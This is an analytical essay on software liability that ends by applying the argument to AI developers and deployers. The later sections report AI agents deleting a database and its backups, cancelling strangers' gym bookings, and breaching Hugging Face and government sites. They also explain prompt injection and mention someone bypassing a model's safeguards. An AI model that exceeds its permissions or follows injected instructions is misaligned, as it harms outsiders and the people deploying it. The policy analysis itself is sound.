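Alan Cox, who then worked for Red Hat, opposed liability for companies as well as volunteers. He gave evidence to the House of Lords inquiry in January 2007, according to a report quoted in Webster's *Linux Guru Argues Against Security Liability* (2007). A reader's summary in LWN's *Comments on "Linux guru argues against security liability (ZDNet UK)"* (2007) says Cox expected liable vendors to forbid customers to install other companies' software, because the vendors could not foresee how the programs would interact. CMSWire quotes Cox describing how "any rational software vendor" would respond. If Cox was right,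 liability for commercial vendors alone could still shut independent and open-source developers out of the market.

The more familiar fear is that volunteers will stop publishing code. Techdirt expects fewer people to write software, which would leave buyers with less choice and vendors with less competition. Schneier's exemption for volunteers would address this fear, but it relies on companies such as Red Hat to sell liability cover. Chase Venters, commenting on Schneier's 2005 post about Schmidt, had already pointed out that Red Hat sells many programs containing code its own developers did not write, so taking responsibility for every line would be a huge risk.

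The exemption is also hard to word. In 2009 Microsoft and the Linux Foundation jointly criticised one for "free software" in guidelines from the American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers. snydeq reports in *Examining Software Liability In the Open Source Community* that they thought it ignored the many ways vendors earn revenue from software. After Heartbleed, a serious flaw discovered in 2014 in the open-source encryption library OpenSSL, Cox described a proposal, close to Schneier's position, that would attach liability only where money was involved. According to La Quadrature du Net's *The Cost of Open Source*, it would cover companies that built open-source code into products they charged for, but not the people who wrote the code.

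The implant lawsuits suggest that an exemption of this kind is worth having. DuPont's sales to implant makers were a small part of its business, and a volunteer who earns nothing from a program has even less reason to risk a lawsuit. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers that took no part in designing or making implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo call this analysis illustrative, and the timing alone cannot show that the exemption caused the recovery.

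In *Questioning the Conventional Wisdom on Liability and Open Source Software* (2024), John Speed Meyers and Paul Gibert, researchers at the security company Chainguard, object to a complete exemption. They accept that there are good reasons to protect volunteers from liability for mistakes, but would consider holding developers liable for knowingly distributing malicious code. In 2018, users discovered that event-stream, an open-source project with more than two million downloads a week, was collecting account details from Bitcoin wallets. Meyers and Gibert would also consider forbidding vendors from including abandoned components, which no longer receive security updates, although it can be hard to tell an abandoned project from a stable one.

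They also doubt that liability would lead companies to invest in the open-source projects they use. Companies might write more code themselves or restrict their programmers to a list of approved components, perhaps one maintained by a trusted outside firm. Chainguard sells vetted open-source software, so it would profit from such lists. Still, the prediction is plausible, and small projects could lose users even if the law exempted their authors.

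### Disclosure instead of liability

In Contrast Security's *Legal liability for insecure software might work, but it's dangerous*, Williams, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, agrees that the market for security is broken but would only require vendors to disclose how they secure their software. Buyers could then decide how much security they wanted, and vendors with embarrassing practices would have to improve them. Williams says that requiring a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, has already led vendors to clean up their use of open source, but offers no figures. Contrast sells security tools for software developers, and disclosure rules would give developers a reason to buy them.

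Buyers can punish the maker of a product they believe is dangerous. Polinsky and Shavell report that Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. It recovered to 24% after the manufacturer introduced tamper-resistant packaging and a large coupon campaign. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports of sudden acceleration, although a government study attributed the acceleration to driver error. But Polinsky and Shavell expect a weaker reaction when losses are small, infrequent, concealed or hard to trace to the product, as they are in many software attacks.

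Publishing a vendor's practices would not tell a victim which program let the attacker in, and it would do little for strangers attacked from hijacked computers. Someone would also have to make sure that vendors told the truth. In *Liability for bugs is part of the solution*, a 2005 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Chris Walsh liked the idea of a "Software Facts" label modelled on food nutrition labels. He also wanted liability, because the fear of a jury would encourage vendors to be honest about quality.

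### Did lawsuits make cars safer?

In the 2012 debate, Schneier argued that liability had made cars safer. TechCentral.ie reports that he credited the courts, while the account on Schneier on Security credits Congress and gives the example of wooden wheels that fell apart at speed. That example fits the courts better, because in the 1916 New York case *MacPherson v. Buick*, the court allowed a driver hurt when a wooden wheel collapsed to sue the manufacturer even though he had bought the car from a dealer. The safety statutes Congress passed in 1966 led to federal standards for new cars, which are regulation rather than liability.

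The evidence for the standards is much better than the evidence for the lawsuits. *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, estimates that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. It values the total benefit at $17.3 trillion and the cost at about $1 trillion. NHTSA was assessing its own rules, and carmakers might have introduced some of the improvements anyway. Many new cars had electronic stability control before it became compulsory, partly because buyers wanted it. But outside researchers also found large effects. One study cited by Polinsky and Shavell, using data from 1975 to 1978, estimated that the standards had saved as many as 9,200 lives.

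The law professor George Priest looked for a similar effect from lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s, when product liability expanded rapidly, and found no discernible change in accident rates. His data included accidents unrelated to defective products, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. Studies of small aircraft also found no fall in fatal accidents attributable to liability, even though manufacturers' liability and defence costs rose about ninefold between the 1970s and the 1980s. According to the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986 but was still paying $20 million a year in liability expenses in 1993.

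Reducing liability may even have made flying safer. In 1994 Congress exempted manufacturers of small aircraft from product liability claims once a plane was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used that age limit to estimate how liability affected accidents. Because manufacturers could no longer change planes they had built decades earlier, the study isolated the behaviour of owners and pilots. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) reports that the end of liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident, apparently because owners and pilots took more care.

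Software customers might also patch more slowly if they expected the vendor to cover their losses, which is a good reason to leave part of the loss with them, as Schneier would. But the aircraft study cannot show whether liability leads manufacturers to design safer products. A software vendor, unlike the maker of an old plane, can also keep improving a product after selling it.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that product liability is often not worth its cost where buyers and regulators already put strong pressure on manufacturers, as they do for many widely sold products. They think liability may be desirable where that pressure is weak. Software is widely sold, but its harms are hard to trace and the United States has few general rules on its security, so by their test the case for liability is stronger for software than for cars.

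### What economic models predict for software

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) compares liability policies in a mathematical model of a software market. Users in the model decide whether to install patches, which takes time and money, and those who don't patch increase the risk for everyone else. The results depend on how often zero-day attacks occur, which exploit a flaw before the vendor can release a patch. The table gives the results for the long run, when the vendor can also invest in better security.

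| Policy | Zero-day attacks are rare | Zero-day attacks are common |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays for losses | It can increase security investment and social welfare. | It is ineffective. |
| Vendor pays for patching | Making the vendor pay the full cost can be the best form of this policy. | Paying part of the cost helps if patching is cheap. |
| Government sets a standard | It can work better than either kind of liability. | Partial payment for patching works better, unless patching is expensive. |

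Making the vendor pay for losses works badly because it can respond by raising its price. In the simple example, the vendor could only fix the flaw or leave it, but in the model it can also limit its liability by selling to fewer people. Those who can no longer afford the program lose its benefits. August finds in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* that this mostly reduces social welfare, even when the vendor invests more in security. August suggests vendors could instead share the cost of patching by giving a discount to customers who agree to patch.

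Lam (2015) reaches a conclusion closer to Schneier's, and quotes him on shared fault. In that model, making the vendor pay part of customers' losses and also meet a minimum security standard can produce the best possible outcome. Both models support standards in some circumstances, and neither supports making vendors pay for all losses. But these results are derived from assumptions about vendors and users, not from data on what vendors did after a change in the law.

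There is no direct evidence of that kind for software, even from 2025 and 2026. No country has held vendors broadly liable long enough to compare the security of their products before and after, and the European Union's revised directive is too new for that comparison.

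## Does the argument carry over to AI companies?

Liability for an AI system can cover three kinds of harm. The system may produce false or harmful output, such as a search summary that falsely accuses a firm of fraud. An outsider may attack the system, often by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the system reads so that it follows them. An AI agent, which takes actions as well as producing text, may do damage that nobody wanted.

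Attacks on AI products resemble attacks on ordinary software. When an AI product gives false output or an agent causes damage, there is often no attacker to share the blame. But two companies may still have to share it, because one company often develops the model and another deploys it.

### Treating an AI system like an employee

In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders put the responsibility on the deployer, writing that "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them". A company answers for its human writers' mistakes and for contracts its staff sign in its name. If it could avoid liability by blaming faulty AI, it would have a reason beyond lower cost to replace its staff with AI. Schneier and Sanders write "We're OK with this outcome" about the prospect that AI lawyers, doctors and media influencers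 may then be unprofitable.

Treating an AI system like an employee would not make the company pay for every error. An employer generally pays for harm an employee causes at work, even if the employer was careful, but only if the employee did something wrong. A careful doctor whose diagnosis turns out to be mistaken has not committed malpractice. A court would therefore need a standard for the AI system's conduct, and the obvious one is what a competent person would have done in the same job. The court would then not have to work out how the model produced its answer.

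The essay's main example is a case from Munich. In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a publishing business together with the German word for "scam". The search produced an AI summary that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps. The regional court, LG München I (2026), found that none of the linked pages connected the publisher with the dubious companies named in the summary. The source listed first did not mention the publisher.

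German law generally requires a search engine to act only after someone reports an obvious violation, because a search engine cannot check the whole web. The court held that AI summaries are different because Google had created new statements, could compare them with their source pages, and was offering a feature people could do without. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a summary makes sense by itself, and that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

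The judgment is narrower than the essay suggests. It is an interim order for Google to stop making the statements, under a rule that does not require fault, and it awards no damages. Because the publisher had complained, the judges did not decide whether Google's duty to check a summary begins only after a complaint. If higher courts adopt that limit, Google will have a reason to correct reported errors but much less reason to prevent them. Nieuws.nl's *Google gaat in beroep tegen Duitse AI-aansprakelijkheid* (2026) reports that Google will appeal.

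The other case is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying after a grandmother's death, that passengers could claim a reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. A page linked in the chatbot's answer said the airline did not accept claims after travel. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded C$650.88 in damages. Schneier and Sanders write that the airline argued its chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but that was the tribunal's description of what the airline's position amounted to. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a disclaimer would have protected the airline. The ruling was also a small-claims decision, which other courts do not have to follow.

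Both companies were answering for systems on their own websites. Neither case decided what a separate developer would owe.

### How much would accuracy cost?

Schneier and Sanders warn that the German ruling could be devastating for Google's summaries, which they say contain 16,000 errors every second. The arithmetic is

5 trillion searches × 10% ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 15,900.

This assumes that every search produces a summary. If only one in five did, the figure would be about 3,200 a second, or still some 270 million a day. The 10% comes from tests reported in the New York Times, and people's everyday searches may be easier or harder than the test questions. Most errors are also harmless, as the essay acknowledges, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people would have a claim. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac says he has one, and is suing Google in Ontario because a summary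 falsely identified him as a sex offender.

Their willingness to let unprofitable uses disappear is harder to defend. Suppose a free legal-advice service gives its users $50 million of help, earns its operator $5 million after expenses and does $10 million of harm to other people. Society gains $45 million. An operator liable for all the harm would lose $5 million and close the service, unless it could make the service safer or persuade users to pay. The externality argument supports closing a service whose harm exceeds its total benefit, but an operator compares the harm only with its own earnings. The difference matters most for free services and for people who could not afford a human lawyer.

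### Disclaimers and free speech

In November, Schneier (2026) put the responsibility on a different company. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* argues that words no person chose are a product, and that "the company that built the model should answer for it".

His main concern was that AI companies describe the same output in whichever way suits their defence. After a 14-year-old boy killed himself following months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, his mother sued the company. The company argued that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product liability law did not apply because it sold a service. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted neither argument as a reason to dismiss the case, but she did not decide whether the company was liable.

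When the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide, the company also claimed protection for speech. It argued in the same document that it offered ChatGPT "as is", without promising accuracy, and that the boy had got around its safeguards. Clive Robinson, commenting on Schneier's essay, saw the same strategy in Microsoft's early software licences.

The "as is" terms resemble older licence disclaimers, but they are likely to protect AI companies less well. The economic loss rule, which defeats many claims over insecure software, does not bar claims over a death. Terms of use also cannot bind someone who never accepted them, such as the Munich publisher. AI companies can also use their warnings to argue that nobody should have relied on the output, but Google tried this argument in Munich and lost.

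The free-speech defence has been used less often in disputes over insecure software. Schneier replies that the American constitution protects expressive choices, and that nobody at the company chose or even read the chatbot's words. The Munich court reasoned similarly when it gave less weight to an opinion because it came from an algorithm. But this does not fully answer Character.AI's argument, which was about readers' rights.

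### Dividing fault between developer and deployer

Schneier has not reconciled his two essays. They do not conflict over Google's summaries, because Google is both developer and deployer, but they would conflict over a chatbot that an airline bought from an AI company. Schneier adds in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (2026) that talk of AI "going rogue" deflects responsibility from whoever gave the instructions, often the AI company itself.

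*AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. The developer could have trained the agent to stop and ask, and the company could have kept its backups where the agent had no access. Schneier's older rule, that the party able to prevent a loss should have an interest in preventing it, suggests making both pay. In another example, an agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. The user could have done very little to prevent that, so most of the responsibility should fall on the developer.

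Suppose 1,000 companies use the same agent, and it does $20 million of damage a year to outsiders, or $20,000 for each company. The developer could prevent half the damage by spending $4 million on safer training. Each deployer could prevent the other half of its own $20,000 by spending $3,000 on tighter permissions. If the developer bears a share *d* of the damage, it takes the precaution when

10*d* > 4, that is, when *d* > 0.4.

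A deployer bears the rest and takes its precaution when

10,000(1 − *d*) > 3,000, that is, when *d* < 0.7.

The developer and the deployers both act if the developer bears between 40% and 70% of the losses. If deployers paid for everything, the developer would not spend its $4 million, and if the developer paid for everything, deployers would not spend their $3,000. Contracts can change who pays. A bank that had to pay for an agent's mistakes could refuse to buy the agent unless the developer agreed to share the cost, but a small shop would have to accept the developer's terms.

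Under joint and several liability, victims would not have to work out how responsibility divides between developer and deployer. They could collect all their damages from the deployer, which would then have to recover the developer's share. The developer would also need to hand over its records, because without them the deployer may be unable to show that the model was at fault.

### The Senate's proposal for rogue agents

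ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI test led to a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm compared the AI agents with employees, much as Schneier and Sanders had. He said the published accounts would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

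The comparison works better for compensation than for punishment. Employers routinely pay for wrongs they did not intend, but the main federal hacking law requires prosecutors to prove that unauthorised access was intentional. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, as saying he would not pursue such a charge under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a cybersecurity lawyer, thought only the first company to suffer such an incident could plausibly say it had not known what its agents might do.

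Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, wanted developers to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Other Republicans worried about falling behind China, a version of the familiar objection about innovation. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would create criminal and civil liability. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. This is essentially a negligence test, which is reasonable for compensation but severe for criminal penalties, since a developer could be guilty without knowing about the danger.

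Ohm wanted strict liability for developers instead. The case for it is strongest when a developer tests its own agent. The developer chooses the task, builds the barriers and keeps the records, while the company the agent breaks into has had no say. American law already applies strict liability to blasting. Strict liability would also make a developer consider whether a dangerous test was worth running at all, whereas liability under a negligence rule depends mostly on how carefully it ran the test.

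Some incidents would produce little compensation under either rule. Schneier examined reports that OpenAI agents had hacked government websites and found that, in one Australian case, the agent had bypassed a site's controls to get a file that was already public. He worries much more about human hackers using AI than about agents acting alone. When there is little or no loss, a court order or a fine would do more than damages. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that an advocacy group suing OpenAI over Hugging Face asked for an order against further unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

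Other proposals would change who can sue. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* describes the AI LEAD Act, which would allow product liability claims in federal court for harm from AI systems. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports on a House bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules, but experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents. If they are right, relying on lawsuits would require new legislation.

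Dean Ball, a policy analyst rather than a security practitioner, would limit lawsuits. His 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that private bodies, overseen by government, certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. This is similar to Dempsey's safe harbour, but it would not obviously cover Hugging Face, where no customer was involved.

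The idea of reasonable safeguards is harder to apply to open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. The developer cannot monitor or withdraw these copies, and users can remove the safeguards. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defence and transparency. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, doubts this, though he also competes with open-weight developers. The British security company Mindgard got around the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, which gives his view some support. If courts expected safeguards that no user could remove, developers could hardly release open weights. A more workable test would be based on what the model can do without its safeguards and whether the developer checked this before releasing it.

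### Prompt injection, a known flaw without a complete fix

Prompt injection does not fit easily into rules written for coding mistakes. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is reading as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), Schneier compared this with the old telephone network, where callers could make free calls by playing the tones that controlled it. Telephone companies solved the problem by moving the control signals to a separate channel, but nobody knows how to do the same for a language model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never eliminate prompt injection.

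Filters help, but attackers can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If Dempsey's list of forbidden weaknesses included prompt injection, anyone selling an agent that reads email or web pages would be liable for almost every successful attack, however much they had spent on security. The European Union's legal defence for undiscoverable defects would not protect them either, because prompt injection is well known.

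Vendors could reply that the danger is unavoidable. American courts have sometimes accepted this defense for useful medicines with unavoidable side effects, if the maker gave proper warnings. But an attack on an AI agent may expose letters from people who, unlike the buyer, were never warned and never agreed to the risk.

A vendor also chooses how much an agent can do. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", warned in 2025 against giving one agent all three of access to private data, exposure to strangers' material and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these blocks the most obvious route for stealing data. Requiring an agent to ask before spending more than $50 also limits how much it can lose at a time. A vendor could therefore be negligent if it gave an agent dangerous permissions by default when a safer arrangement would have worked, even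 though selling an agent that is open to prompt injection is not necessarily negligent. A deployer that later switched on those permissions would be partly at fault.

### When AI makes bugs cheap to find

Schneier wrote of the surge in AI-discovered flaws, "It is a new world out there" (*AI Vulnerability Finding*, 2026). Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

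Cheaper searches for flaws could make more vendors negligent. Under a formula associated with the American judge Learned Hand, a company must take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. If a flaw has a 2% chance of causing a $10 million loss, the expected loss is $200,000. A vendor could reasonably skip a $500,000 manual audit that would find the flaw, but not a $20,000 AI search that would also find it. The vendor could not defend itself merely by showing that its competitors skipped the search too. In 1932 Hand's court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs did not carry radios.

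Many of the flaws that AI finds remain unfixed, however. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports VulnCheck's count from Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. Only 217, about 4% of the total, were marked as fixed, and another 4,866 had been reported to the software's maintainers. Until those are fixed, attackers with similar tools can find them too. One of Schneier's readers argued that the surge in discoveries was good news because the bugs had been there all along, but that holds only once somebody fixes them.

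The backlog also gives vendors that cannot fix everything a reason not to search for flaws, because a report in a vendor's files is evidence that it knew about one. A court could counter this incentive by treating a failure to search as careless, while protecting a vendor that searched and repaired the most dangerous flaws first. According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities. At that rate they would exploit around 70 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger, but a vendor would have to guess which ones.
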